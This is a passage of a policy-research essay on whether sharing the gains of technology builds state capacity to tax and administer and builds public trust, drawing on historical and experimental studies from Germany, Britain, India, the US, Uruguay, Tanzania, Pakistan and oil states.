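IFOW's summary of Gingrich concludes that governments should create new economic winners instead of only compensating losers. This fits evidence that workers who gained from digital technology tended to support the party in power. The evidence on policies that try to create winners is mixed. Foster and Frieden found no link between spending on training and the overall populist vote, but among individual voters, higher spending was associated with more support for the radical right. Training may miss the workers who lose out, since much of it goes to young people entering the labour market.

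Crescenzi and colleagues found that EU funds reduced hostility to the EU only where jobs improved, which supports the case for creating winners. In Italy, by contrast, Albanese and colleagues found no sign that the funds increased employment, the number of businesses or the population, and the effect on votes was the same whether the money went to public works, to households and firms, or to local government. They conclude that people responded to the money as short-term relief. If they are right, compensation can reduce protest without rebuilding a local economy, but the effect may last only as long as the payments.

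## Whether sharing builds a state that can tax and administer

Even if the Italian payments calmed voters only while the money lasted, sharing the gains could still help a later government by leaving it capable officials and good records.

Many states have little capacity to tax and administer. Low-income countries typically collect between 10 and 20 per cent of national income in tax, and high-income countries about 40 per cent, according to *Why do developing countries tax so little?* Sharing the gains of new technology might help close this gap, or it might be possible only in states that already have good tax offices.

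### When rulers invest in the power to tax

Besley and Persson model the power to tax as an investment. Their model has two groups of equal size and income, one of which is in power. The rulers can spend money today on inspectors, registers and a way of taxing wages before workers receive them. By the time this brings in more revenue, the other group may be in power and decide who gets it.

The version in Persson (2011), in *Pillars of Prosperity*, also includes limits on what rulers can do. Three quantities matter:

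- *p* is the chance that the rulers lose power before the extra revenue arrives.
- *s* is the share of any cash handout that the law or the constitution makes rulers give to the other group. It runs from 0 to ½, which means equal shares.
- *a* is what £1 of spending on public goods, such as defence, is worth to each person.

Suppose the state collects £1 from each person and hands the money out as cash. Each member of the group in power gets £2(1 − *s*), and each member of the other group gets £2*s*. Rulers therefore choose public goods if *a* is at least 2(1 − *s*), and cash otherwise.

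Let *V* be what today's rulers expect £1 of future tax per person to be worth to each of them. If it will go on public goods, *V* equals *a*, whoever is in power. If it will go on cash, then

*V* = 2[(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) + *ps*].

The tax costs each of them £1, so they invest only if *V* is greater than 1. They keep investing until *Y*(*V* − 1) = *cm*, where *Y* is future income per person, *m* is the cost of making a slightly higher tax rate enforceable, and *c* is the value to them of that money today. That is, rulers strengthen the tax office until the net gain they expect from a little more revenue equals the cost of being able to collect it.

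Three kinds of state can result. In this example, £1 of public goods is worth £1.20 to each person.

| Kind of state | *s* | *p* | Use of the money | *V* | Do rulers invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest | 0.45 | Any | Public goods | £1.20 | Yes |
| Redistributive | 0.10 | 0.2 | Cash, mostly for the group in power | £1.48 | Yes |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.8 | Cash, mostly for the group in power | £0.52 | No |

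Rulers of a common-interest state build a tax office without worrying about who will run it later, because their rivals would spend the money on the same things. In a redistributive state, a group that is secure in power builds one to enrich itself. Rulers of a weak state don't build one because they expect their rivals to use it against them.

Constraints on rulers, such as a strong parliament, raise *s*, but a small rise can reduce investment. In the redistributive state, raising *s* from 0.10 to 0.30 lowers *V* from £1.48 to £1.24, because rulers who expect to stay in power keep less of the money. They still prefer cash to public goods, since cash brings them £1.40.

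A need that everyone shares can lead the rulers of a weak state to invest. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a war that would make £1 of defence worth £2.50 to each person. *V* rises from £0.52 to 0.3 × £2.50 + 0.7 × £0.52, or about £1.11, and the rulers start to invest. War is the main example, but Besley and Persson say that any national programme serving a common interest would work the same way, including a universal welfare state or health service.

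### What the model implies for sharing

In the model, rulers build the capacity to tax because of how they expect the revenue to be spent later. Unless they are confident of staying in power, a benefit gives them a reason to build that capacity only if they expect to still value the benefit after losing office. A health service open to everyone meets this condition, but payments to the governing party's supporters do not.

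Equal cash payments give rulers little reason to invest in the tax office. If *s* is ½, £1 of tax comes back as £1 whoever governs, so *V* is 1 and there is no gain to cover the cost of inspectors. This assumes that the two groups have equal incomes. If one group is poorer, its members receive more from an equal payment than they pay in tax, and members of the richer group receive less. Poor rulers then have a reason to strengthen the tax office before they lose power, and rich rulers have the opposite incentive, as Zissimos argued.

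Building one kind of state capacity makes it more worthwhile to build another. Courts that enforce contracts raise incomes, and a state that can tax those incomes gains more from good courts. A sharing scheme that led a government to improve its tax office could therefore also lead it to improve its courts.

The evidence for the model comes mostly from comparing countries. Besley and Persson report that countries that spent a larger share of the years from 1816 to 1975 at war with other states now have stronger tax and legal systems, as do countries with a longer history of democracy. Besley, Persson and Dann (2021), in *Pillars of Prosperity*, found that the link between taxation and property protection held in newer data. They did not test for cause and effect, and they say there are few natural experiments that would let them do so.

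These comparisons provide much more evidence about war than about sharing. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) links the history of the income tax largely to war. Britain introduced its first income tax in the 1798 budget, during the war with France. The United States introduced one in 1861, during the Civil War, and Sweden did so the same year to pay for its armed forces. Britain began deducting income tax from pay in 1944. If war led states to build tax offices that welfare states later used, sharing deserves less of the credit.

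### Insurance offices in Germany

The case that sharing built state capacity is stronger for administration than for taxation. Under Germany's health insurance law of 1883, workers held two-thirds of the seats on the boards of the local funds, matching their share of contributions. The funds collected contributions, checked claims and dealt with doctors. *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (1991) reports that by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held positions in the insurance funds and offices, the labour courts and the labour exchanges. Hundreds had become "friendly visitors" in city poor relief, a job traditionally done by the middle class.

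The scheme therefore gave the party that had opposed it practice in running public institutions. That skill did not spread evenly through the government. In 1905 Bavaria's factory inspectors found 2,396 breaches of the rules on school attendance and youth employment, but the courts convicted only 117 employers and fined them very little.

The insurance also did little to increase the empire's power to tax. Contributions went to the insurance funds, not the treasury. Bismarck had hoped to help pay for social insurance with a state tobacco monopoly, which would have given the central government an income of its own, but parliament rejected it in 1882. The member states kept control of income tax until 1919 and 1920, when the new republic took it over to meet the costs of the lost war.

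### Pensions and taxes in Britain

Britain paid its first old-age pensions out of general taxation, so it had to raise more tax. From January 1909 people over 70 with low incomes could claim up to five shillings a week without having paid any contributions. The government used its existing excise officers to check the claims and its post offices to pay out the money. Claims were difficult to check in Ireland because full registration of births had begun only in 1864, so many claimants could not prove their age.

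In 1909, spending on pensions and new battleships left the chancellor, David Lloyd George, about £16 million short. His budget raised income tax on the better-off and added a supertax on incomes above £5,000. Until then officials had collected most income tax at source, for example from the company paying a dividend, so they seldom knew a rich person's total income. The supertax required rich people to declare it. The House of Lords rejected the budget but passed it after an election, and in 1911 the Lords lost their power to block money bills.

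Lloyd George also taxed increases in the value of land, which meant valuing land across the whole country. The tax raised little, and Parliament abolished it in 1920. But the Valuation Office, which the government had set up to do the work, outlived the tax and later took over valuing property for local taxes. This is close to what the early-sharing claim predicts.

The National Insurance Act of 1911 drew on the German example. It insured most manual workers against sickness and about 2.25 million against unemployment, in trades such as building and shipbuilding where work was irregular. Labour exchanges, which the government had begun to open in 1910, paid unemployment benefit and checked whether claimants could find work. The state relied on friendly societies, trade unions and insurance companies to administer sickness benefit, so it ran only part of the scheme itself.

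Of the European cases, Britain best supports the claim that sharing builds a state that can tax and administer, but the taxes of 1909 were in large part meant to pay for battleships. Britain also already had a permanent income tax and a civil service that recruited by examination. Sharing extended the capacity of a state that was already strong, which doesn't show that it can build capacity in a weak one.

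### Payment cards in India

A study in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh comes closer to an experiment on building administrative capacity. The state already ran a scheme that guaranteed paid work to rural households, and it paid pensions to poor people who were old, widowed or disabled. Officials and middlemen often delayed the money or kept some of it. The government decided to pay through biometric "Smartcards", which let a village agent check a person's fingerprints before handing over the cash.

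For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the government to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The cards came early to 112 subdistricts and late to 45. The researchers then surveyed about 8,000 households. After two years, only about half of the payments in the early areas used the new system. Even so, workers on the job scheme were getting their money faster and earning 24 per cent more from the scheme, while the government spent no more. The share of the scheme's money that went missing fell by about 41 per cent. The time workers saved was worth as much as the system cost, and beneficiaries overwhelmingly preferred it.

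The random order makes this strong evidence that a state can quickly get better at paying people. But the experiment varied the cards, not the benefits, so it cannot show that having benefits to pay made the state build the system, though they did give the government a use for it. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* also notes that Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many other Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project, so others may struggle to copy it.

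Jharkhand, a poorer state, got a worse result from similar technology. It required people to prove their identity with Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, to buy subsidised food. Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* reports a randomised trial by the same three researchers, which found that the checks did not reduce theft and made it more costly for people to collect their food. The checks also shut out some people, mainly in households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar numbers.

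Between 2016 and 2018 Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it believed were fake. The Wire reports a survey that found close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. A register makes it easier to withhold benefits as well as to pay them.

### Civil War pensions in the United States

Sharing on a large scale can also damage a state's ability to share again. In 1862 Congress granted pensions to soldiers disabled while fighting for the Union and to the families of those who died. In 1890 it extended them to any Union veteran who had served for 90 days and could no longer do manual work, whatever the cause. By 1893 pensions took about 40 per cent of federal revenue. In 1910, a year after Britain began paying old-age pensions, about 28 per cent of American men aged 65 or over received a federal pension.

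The sociologist Theda Skocpol argues in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) that the federal Civil War pension scheme served party politics. The Republicans favoured high import duties to protect manufacturers, and pensions gave them a popular way to spend the revenue. Politicians pursued claims on behalf of voters, and officials hurried them through in closely fought states before elections. Neither Confederate veterans nor immigrants who arrived after the war received anything from the scheme. Because import duties paid for the pensions, the federal government did not have to learn to tax incomes.

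When reformers in the early twentieth century proposed pensions for workers, many educated Americans thought of the veterans' scheme and expected more corruption. Skocpol believes this helped delay a wider welfare state, and the United States had no national old-age insurance until 1935. In *Why Not Equal Protection?* (1984), she and Ann Orloff compared the United States with Britain, which had reformed its civil service before most working men could vote. In America, mass parties formed before such reform and filled government jobs with their supporters.

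The pensions may not have caused much of the delay. American courts struck down labour laws, employers resisted new taxes, and trade unions were divided over state insurance. The pensions also reduced the need for a general scheme in the North, because many old men there already had an income. The Pension Bureau had some administrative skill, since it kept service records and medical reports on hundreds of thousands of people. But it lacked a reputation for deciding claims on their merits, so its skills were of little use to reformers.

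The case fits the model fairly well. A party that expected to hold power spent the money mainly on its own side and raised it through the easiest tax to collect.

### Money that needs no taxpayers

Some governments can share gains without taxing their citizens, because they own oil or gas. Persson shows that of two countries with the same national income, the one that gets more of it from natural resources or cash aid has less reason to invest in its tax office and courts, because those investments bring returns only on what people produce.

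Such income also makes power more worth fighting for. Besley and Persson add armies to their model and find that the outcome depends on the ratio of government revenue to wages, which determine the cost of soldiers. When the ratio is low there is peace, when it is higher the rulers use force to suppress the opposition, and when it is very high both sides fight. In data on about 125 countries since 1960, they found a robust link between commodity prices and civil war, in the direction the model predicts.

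*State-Building in Resource-Rich Economies* (Jensen, 2011) found that a 1 per cent rise in the share of government income from oil and gas was associated with a 1.4 per cent fall in the state's capacity to tax.

Political scientists add that people who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in government. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) supports this with an experiment in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the authorities introduced a property tax campaign in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or send in an assessment of the government. But the experiment shows what happens when a state starts to tax, and participation may not fall in the same way when a country finds oil and relies less on tax.

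Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy in the long run. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than other countries with similar incomes. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over a much longer period, in some cases from 1800, and found that they did not become less democratic as their resource income grew. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) replied that the harm appears only from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If this is right, the damage comes from rulers controlling the money rather than from the oil itself.

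Norway's local councils offer a finer test because some of them earn a lot from hydroelectric power. Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local Natural Resource Curse?*, used rainfall and the steepness of rivers to predict which councils would be rich. Councils with more revenue provided services less efficiently, but revenue from power stations reduced efficiency no more than tax revenue did. This counts against the idea that resource income is especially corrupting, at least in a country with strong institutions.

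### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

Norway was already collecting roughly a third of its national income in tax when it began to produce oil in 1971. Since 1996 it has put its oil revenue into a public wealth fund, which was worth about $2 trillion by 2025. Under its spending rule, the government aims over time to use no more than the fund's expected real return, now put at 3 per cent a year. That money goes into the ordinary budget, which parliament debates and votes on. Norwegians receive no dividend from the fund and still pay high taxes. The oil money therefore goes through institutions that Norway built before it found oil.

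Alaska voters approved a state oil fund in 1976, the state abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid an equal yearly dividend to every resident who qualifies. The dividend is popular, and in 1999 more than four in five voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But when oil revenue fell, the state had no personal income tax or statewide sales tax to help make up the loss. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the payment each year. Politicians have since argued repeatedly over how to divide the earnings between dividends and public services. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same amount as in 1982, though inflation had made it worth far less.

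Alaska's experience is relevant to proposals for AI wealth funds because its dividend gave citizens a strong interest in protecting the fund, while the state's power to tax them shrank. The dividend did build some administrative capacity, since officials check the residence of several hundred thousand applicants a year. Alaska also remained a democracy, so a state can share resource income directly and still hold elections.

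Kuwait shares its wealth generously but gives its people limited control over government. Citizens pay no personal income tax and receive free health care, cheap electricity and, very often, a government job. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the government gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, officially to mark national anniversaries. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could question ministers, but the emir suspended it in 2024, and the benefits gave citizens no means of stopping him.

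Oil states can still build tax systems when they need the money. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax in 2018, after several years of lower oil prices, and raised it to 15 per cent in 2020. It did so without creating an elected parliament, so the power to tax can grow without the accountability that often came with it in Europe.

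## Whether sharing makes people trust and support their government

Even a state that can tax without consulting anyone needs people to accept its decisions. The other half of the third premise is that sharing strengthens people's belief in their government's right to govern. Researchers seldom measure that belief directly. Instead, they ask people whether they approve of the government or trust its officials, or they look at what people voluntarily do for their country. Approving of current officials is different from believing in the government's right to govern, so it matters which measure a study used.

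### Why people accept authority

The simplest explanation is that people accept a government because they gain from it. If so, sharing wins the support of those who receive more than they pay, and that support should end when the payments stop.

Levi gave a different account in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), arguing that people pay taxes fairly willingly when they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that others will pay too. On this view, a benefit could reduce loyalty if people think the rich are avoiding the taxes that fund it.

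For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People who had dealt with the police or the courts judged them more by whether the treatment was fair than by whether they got what they wanted. Someone who is refused a benefit might therefore still respect the benefit office if it treated them fairly.

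The Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein argues that benefits build trust when they go to everyone and officials have no say in who deserves them. A means test, which limits a benefit to people below a certain income, gives officials discretion and makes neighbours suspect each other of cheating. In *Making and Breaking Social Capital* (2005), Staffan Kumlin and Rothstein found that Swedes who had used means-tested benefits trusted other people less, while those who had contact with universal services tended to trust others more. Hardship, rather than the means test, may have lowered the trust of people who needed means-tested help, so the survey supports the theory only moderately.

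These accounts disagree about who should become more loyal when a government introduces a new payment.

| Why people accept authority | Who should become more loyal |
|---|---|
| They benefit | People who receive more than they pay in tax |
| Others contribute too | Anyone who thinks that everybody is paying their share, including taxpayers who receive nothing |
| Procedures are fair | Anyone who thinks the rules were fair, including people who were refused |
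| Benefits are universal and impartial | Most people, if nobody has to prove that they deserve the payment |

### The GI Bill

Policy feedback is the way a policy changes the politics that follow it. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler studied an American example in *Soldiers to Citizens* (2005). The GI Bill of 1944 paid the tuition and living costs of veterans who went to college or trained for a trade, and nearly eight million used it. Mettler surveyed veterans in the late 1990s and found that those who had used the education benefit had joined more civic organisations and taken part in more political activities between 1950 and 1964 than similar veterans who had not.

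She gives two reasons. Education gave veterans skills and incomes that made it easier to take part. The scheme also treated them with respect, because almost anyone with 90 days' service and no dishonourable discharge qualified, whatever their income. Many told her they felt they owed something in return. Joe Soss found the reverse when he interviewed Americans on means-tested welfare in the 1990s. They depended on caseworkers' judgement, and many concluded that speaking up to any part of government was pointless.

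Veterans who chose to study may already have been more active, and Mettler asked them about events at least 34 years earlier. Taking part in politics is also different from supporting the government, since an active citizen may oppose it.

### The New Deal and the Second World War

Better evidence comes from the generation that fought the war. Before 1933, most Americans had dealt with the federal government only through the post office. By 1939, after six years of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, the government was the country's largest employer and had paid farmers, refinanced about a million home loans and set up old-age support.

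Caprettini and Voth (2022), in *New Deal, New Patriots*, tested whether people who gained from this spending did more for their country after 1941. They measured sacrifice in each county by purchases of war bonds, the number of men who volunteered for the Army, and the number of medals for bravery. War bonds tied up savings for ten years at a low return. The draft took about one eligible man in five, so volunteering made service about five times as likely. Caprettini and Voth compared counties within the same state, and allowed for how many local men had volunteered and won medals in the First World War.

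Counties that received twice as much in federal grants bought 19 per cent more war bonds, had 8 per cent more volunteers and won 16 per cent more medals, although the medal result was less certain. The effect of relief was modest. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of grants added between 6 and 15 volunteers, a rise of 3.4 to 8.5 per cent on the median county's 176.

Caprettini and Voth matched Army records with the 1940 census to see whether the people who received help were the ones who volunteered, which county totals cannot show. They analysed about 12 million men of military age. Men who had worked for the Works Progress Administration, which gave jobs to the unemployed, were a third more likely to volunteer. Homeowners volunteered more where the government had given more help with mortgages, and farmers volunteered more where it had spent more on farms.

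The study compares similar men within many thousands of groups. For example, Joseph Hazard and Nathaniel Nernitte were both 21 in 1940, white, unmarried labourers in St Louis with an elementary education, and each had earned $350 the year before. Hazard worked for the Works Progress Administration and Nernitte worked for himself. Hazard volunteered three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Nernitte never did. But the study linked only 28.7 per cent of soldiers to a census entry, so the data must count many volunteers as men who stayed at home, which probably makes the comparison less accurate.

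The Agricultural Adjustment Administration paid farmers to take land out of production, which put many farm labourers out of work. Among soldiers who had worked in agriculture, farmers were more likely to have volunteered where this spending was higher, while labourers were markedly less likely. A scheme that pays one group at another's expense can therefore lose loyalty as well as gain it. This matters for any policy that pays the owners of a new machine but not the workers it replaces.

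### Whether relief was the cause

Local wages and unemployment accounted for at most 6 per cent of the link between New Deal spending and wartime sacrifice. Hardship could have contributed to the link, because the government sent more relief to places in trouble and a man with poor prospects gives up less by joining the Army. But unemployed men were no more likely to volunteer than others, and hardship would not explain why the counties that received more relief bought more bonds.

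To better isolate the effect of farm support on patriotism, Caprettini and Voth used two factors that affected how much support a county received but had no other obvious connection with patriotism: the number of summer months of severe drought between 1933 and 1939, and how long the local congressman had sat on the House Agriculture Committee. Both predicted more farm support. Doubling the support predicted by these factors led to 1.9 more volunteers per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 6, and about a third more medals.

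Droughts might make people more patriotic by themselves, for example by teaching neighbours to help each other. Several checks suggest that they did not:

- Droughts between 1897 and 1932, when farmers got little federal help, did not predict sacrifice in the Second World War.
- Droughts before the First World War did not predict volunteering or medals in that war.
- Counties with a congressman on the committee in 1911–13 were no more patriotic in either war.
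- In the tenth of counties that received least farm support, neither droughts nor committee seats had a significant effect.

The effects estimated from droughts and committee seats are much larger than those from the simple comparison. Caprettini and Voth think this is because drought payments reached people in distress and did not require farmers to farm less land, so they harmed fewer labourers. That is plausible, but it means the large figures reflect emergency help to farmers and are a poor guide to what a routine payment would achieve. The results for volunteers and medals leave out nine states, including Kansas and Nebraska, where the surviving Army records are poor.

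People appear to have been loyal to the country in return for its help, rather than to Roosevelt. Farm support had a similar effect in counties that had barely voted for him in 1940 and in his strongholds, and his share of the vote explained at most 2.2 per cent of the effect.

This fits the idea that people return what they receive better than it fits Rothstein's theory. Money that a county got because its congressman sat on the right committee was not given out impartially, yet it seems to have earned loyalty. People there may not have known why they received so much.

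Caprettini and Voth accept that if people repay benefits with loyalty, higher taxes should have made them less patriotic. They suggest that the benefits were concentrated on particular places and groups while the taxes were spread widely. Their comparison of counties, like Kersting's of German constituencies, would miss a loss of loyalty that was the same everywhere, so it does not show how much loyalty the country gained overall. Volunteering to fight a foreign enemy is also an unusual test, because people might do that and still refuse to accept a government's decision about their jobs.

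### War bonds that lost their value

War savings bonds, which had served as a sign of loyalty, later became a grievance. More than 85 million Americans bought them. The government told buyers they were the safest and most desirable investment in the world, and in a 1944 poll 91 per cent of adults agreed that they were a good one. Prices then rose steeply in 1946–48, when wartime price controls ended, and again in 1950–51 with the Korean War. A family that bought a bond in mid-1944 and cashed it in any time after mid-1946 lost at least 22 per cent of its purchasing power.

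*Inflation, War Bonds, and the Rise of Republicans in the 1950s* (Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski, 2023) compares how counties voted in presidential elections from 1936 to 1956. Counties that bought more war bonds in 1944 were not moving towards the Republicans before that year, but they did so in 1952, when the Democrats had held the presidency for nearly twenty years. A one-standard-deviation increase in bond purchases raised the Republican vote share by 1.23 percentage points, compared with a median share of 46.9 per cent. The effect was probably too small to have decided the election.

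Richer counties bought more bonds and might have turned Republican anyway. But although bank savings lost even more of their value, they had a much weaker effect on votes, perhaps because the government had promised bond buyers a good investment. Brunet and colleagues also allowed for each county's volunteers and medals, so the result does not simply reflect the views of patriotic places. They found a similar effect when they predicted bond purchases from how many people had subscribed to bonds in the First World War.

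An earlier draft, *Inflation, War Bond Ownership, and the Rise of Republicans in the 1950s* (2023), found that counties with more war contracts moved less towards the Republicans. Local factory work seems to have kept some voters loyal to the Democrats while falling bond values drove others away.

The same thing had happened a generation earlier. Hilt and Rahn (2020), in *Financial Asset Ownership and Political Partisanship*, found that counties where more people owned First World War liberty bonds turned against the Democrats in 1920 and 1924. The bonds had lost value under a Democratic president and recovered under a Republican one.

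In both cases voters punished a party, but neither study found that they stopped accepting the state's authority. The bonds still show a risk of sharing gains by giving people financial assets. Owners get a stake in the country, but also a reason to blame the government when their assets lose value.

### Cash in Uruguay

Modern cash transfers allow more exact tests. Governments often use a score to decide who qualifies, so researchers can compare families just above and just below the cut-off, as others did with regions on either side of the EU's funding threshold.

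In 2005 a left-wing coalition took office in Uruguay after a severe economic crisis and started a temporary scheme that paid the poorest households about $70 a month, more than half of what the average applicant had reported earning. The scheme reached nearly a tenth of all households and cost 0.41 per cent of national income a year. For *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2009), Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito surveyed 1,942 households close to the cut-off. Recipients were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely than non-recipients to prefer the government to the previous one, and their confidence in the president was 9 points higher.

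The scheme ended in December 2007. Two or three months later, recipients were no longer better off than the families just above the cut-off, but they were still 8 to 12 points more favourable to the government. By then a new scheme had replaced it and accepted families from both groups equally, though former recipients were more likely to hold a food card. Without those who still had the card, the gap was about 8 points.

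Manacorda and colleagues explain this with a model of learning. People do not know how much a party cares about families like theirs, so they treat each payment as evidence. Suppose a family's original guess counts for half as much as one period's payment. In the first period, recipients got about $90 a month, including the food card, and non-recipients got nothing. Recipients then expect $60 more a month in future than non-recipients do (90 ÷ 1.5). In the second period both groups get the same, and the gap in expectations falls to $36 (90 ÷ 2.5). After ten periods of equal treatment it is about $8. If this is right, support outlasts the payments but fades as both groups receive the same treatment. Gratitude would also fit the survey results, and two rounds of interviews are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

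Large majorities of both recipients and non-recipients thought that some families had received money they should not have, but recipients were less critical. Of the recipients, 84 per cent approved of the scheme, compared with 58 per cent of non-recipients. Getting the money made people readier to believe that the rules were fair, so the effects of fair treatment and personal benefit are hard to separate.

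### Village committees in Tanzania

Tanzania's cash transfer scheme gives some evidence on trust in officials as well as approval of politicians. From 2010, the government paid poor households in 40 of 80 villages, chosen at random, $12 to $36 every two months if their children attended school and clinics. Each village elected a committee to choose the recipients and hand out the money.

Evans, Holtemeyer and Kosec (2018), in *Cash Transfers Increase Trust in Local Government*, found that cash transfers in Tanzania left the share of households who said leaders could generally be trusted about 5 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The share was 81 per cent at the start. Trust barely rose in the villages that received payments, but it fell in the other villages studied at about the same rate as in the rest of the country, so the payments seem to have prevented a loss of trust.

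After two and a half years, trust in the committee that handed out the money was 26 points higher, and trust in the elected village council was 8 points higher. Trust in the village executive officer, whom the district appoints, did not clearly change. The gains in general trust came entirely from villages that had held at least four public meetings, the legal minimum, in the year before the scheme. This fits Tyler's theory, since people there could hear how the committee chose recipients. But Evans and colleagues did not assign the meetings at random, and villages that met more often may have been better run in other ways.

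People had more trust and said they were more willing to work on community projects, but they were no more likely to do so or to vote. However, their village leaders were more often able to produce the records of the school and health committees.

### Who was left out in Pakistan

Pakistan's national scheme, the Benazir Income Support Programme, began in 2008 and was named after the assassinated leader of the party then in government. It paid women in poor families about 1,000 rupees a month, roughly 6 per cent of household spending. Members of parliament nominated the recipients until 2011, when the government began using a poverty score to select them.

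*Winning or buying hearts and minds?* (Ghorpade and Justino, 2019) reports that 36.3 per cent of people receiving payments were satisfied with the government, compared with 29.2 per cent of other people. Among families close to the eligibility cut-off, recipients were more satisfied only in communities that had been in the scheme for more than two years, where politicians had chosen the first recipients. Ghorpade and Justino interpret this as a sign of clientelism, the exchange of favours for political support. Another possible explanation is that people need two years of regular payments before they trust them.

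Kosec and Mo (2022), in *Does Relative Deprivation Condition the Effects of Social Protection Programs*, used the same household survey with the government's own scores, and added an experiment in which interviewers prompted some respondents to feel poor compared with other people. Without the prompt, the payments made little lasting difference to political support. With it, recipients became more satisfied, and people who had missed out became less satisfied by a larger amount.

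A study that only compares recipients with people who just missed out cannot tell gratitude in the first group from resentment in the second. Suppose a scheme pays a fifth of households and raises their support for the government by 3 points, while support falls by 7 points among another fifth who nearly qualify and stays the same among everyone else. The study would find a gap of 10 points in the government's favour, though its support across the country had fallen by 0.8 points. Manacorda and colleagues checked for this in Uruguay. Families who missed out there had about as much confidence in the president as a national survey would predict, so most of the gap came from higher support among recipients.

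The Pakistani experiment is an argument for broad sharing, because nobody narrowly misses out on a payment that goes to everyone. But none of these studies compared a universal payment with a targeted one, so the advantage of broad sharing is an inference.

### Who gets the credit

A later government can draw on people's gratitude only if people credit the state and not just whoever was in office. The New Deal study is the best evidence that gratitude can go to the country as a whole. In Uruguay it went at least partly to the president, and in Tanzania to the elected people who handled the money. Evans and colleagues cite Cesar Zucco's finding that governments gained votes from cash transfers only for a short time, and only in presidential elections. German workers credited the opposition for Bismarck's insurance.

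People may also fail to credit anyone for the benefits they receive. In *The Submerged State* (2011), Mettler reports a 2008 survey that asked Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme. Of those who had claimed tax relief on their mortgage interest, 60 per cent said no, as did 44 per cent of those who had received Social Security retirement or survivors' benefits. A government could share a great deal through the tax system without most people realising it had helped them.

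## Whether what early sharing builds lasts into a larger change

Suppose three countries each have a million workers earning £20,000 a year, and each government spends £3 billion over ten years on sharing the gains of a new technology. The first government uses an old tax list to send every worker a single cheque for £3,000. The second insures workers against unemployment, paying £10,000 a year to each of the 30,000 people who are out of work at any one time. It funds this with a tax on wages and keeps a register of who has a job and who has lost one. The third pays a pension of £10,000 a year to 30,000 dockers, who have a strong union. A later technology puts 300,000 people out of work, ten times as many as before.

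The government that sent cheques doesn't know who has lost a job. If it finds another £3 billion, it can send everyone another £3,000. The same money would give each unemployed person £10,000, but the government would first have to set up an office during a crisis to identify them.

The government with unemployment insurance can find most of the unemployed in its register and pay them within weeks, but it has trouble raising the money. Claims rise from £300 million a year to £3 billion while the number of people earning wages falls from 970,000 to 700,000, so the tax on wages would have to rise about fourteenfold, from about 1.5 per cent to more than 21 per cent. Taxing the profits of the new technology would be easier on the remaining workers, but this government has never taxed profits.

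The government with the dockers' pension has capable officials, but its good records cover only dockers. If it opened the scheme to the newly unemployed without adding money, each payment would fall from £10,000 to about £900, and the dockers would have good reason to strike.

Carry-over means using institutions or trust built in one transition during a later one. For an institution to carry over, it has to survive until the later transition, officials have to be able to adapt it to a new task, and the people who benefit from it must not block the changes the new transition requires. Trust can carry over too. For example, counties that had received more New Deal money bought more war bonds a few years later.

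### Divided countries after the shocks of the 1970s

The best-known evidence that a country's existing institutions affect how it copes with a later shock comes from the 1970s, when oil prices jumped and the prices of many other traded goods swung widely. In *Where Did All the Growth Go?*, Rodrik (1999) asked why so many economies stopped growing afterwards. More than 50 countries had per-person growth of at least 3 per cent a year between 1960 and 1975, but only nine of them kept that up after 1975.

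Rodrik argues that a shock starts a fight over who should bear the loss. He expects the damage to growth to depend on the size of the shock multiplied by the society's latent conflict and divided by the strength of its institutions for managing conflict. He gave the main results in an earlier lecture, *Globalization, Social Conflict and Economic Growth* (1997). For 92 countries, he multiplied the size of the trade shock by the degree of ethnic and linguistic division and by the lack of democracy. For each standard deviation higher a country scored on this index, its change in annual growth from 1960–75 to 1975–89 was 1.2 percentage points worse. Over fourteen years, that would leave a country about 15 per cent poorer. When he used income inequality and the quality of government instead of ethnic division and democracy, the figure was 0.7 points. Openness to trade, debt and the size of government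 added almost nothing to the explanation.

*Political Institutions and Growth Collapses*, by Gaviria, Panizza and colleagues, describes the reasoning behind the study. Two groups have always divided national income equally, and a shock shrinks it, say from 100 to 80. If both accept less, each gets 40. If one holds out for its old 50 and the other gives way, they get 50 and 30. If both hold out, the quarrel destroys another 15 and each gets 32.5. Each group does better by holding out whatever the other does, so both end up with 32.5 instead of 40. Good institutions prevent this by fixing the shares in advance, through rules that a group can't change by making trouble.

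Gaviria and colleagues then checked the results and found that Rodrik's main measure of government quality came from ratings for the 1980s, after growth had collapsed, and that raters may mark a government down because its economy is doing badly. They replaced it with a measure from 1970–75 of how far a country's legislature could block its executive. Across 87 countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in the old measure went with growth 1.5 points better, while the same rise in the new one went with growth just over half a point better.

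The other problem is with the combined index. Gaviria and colleagues replaced one of its three parts with random numbers and ran the analysis 10,000 times for each of seven versions. In six versions, the index still appeared to predict growth very well. The other two parts can produce this close fit by themselves, so it is poor evidence that institutions matter. Analyses that include each factor separately provide better evidence, and in those institutions still have a moderate effect.

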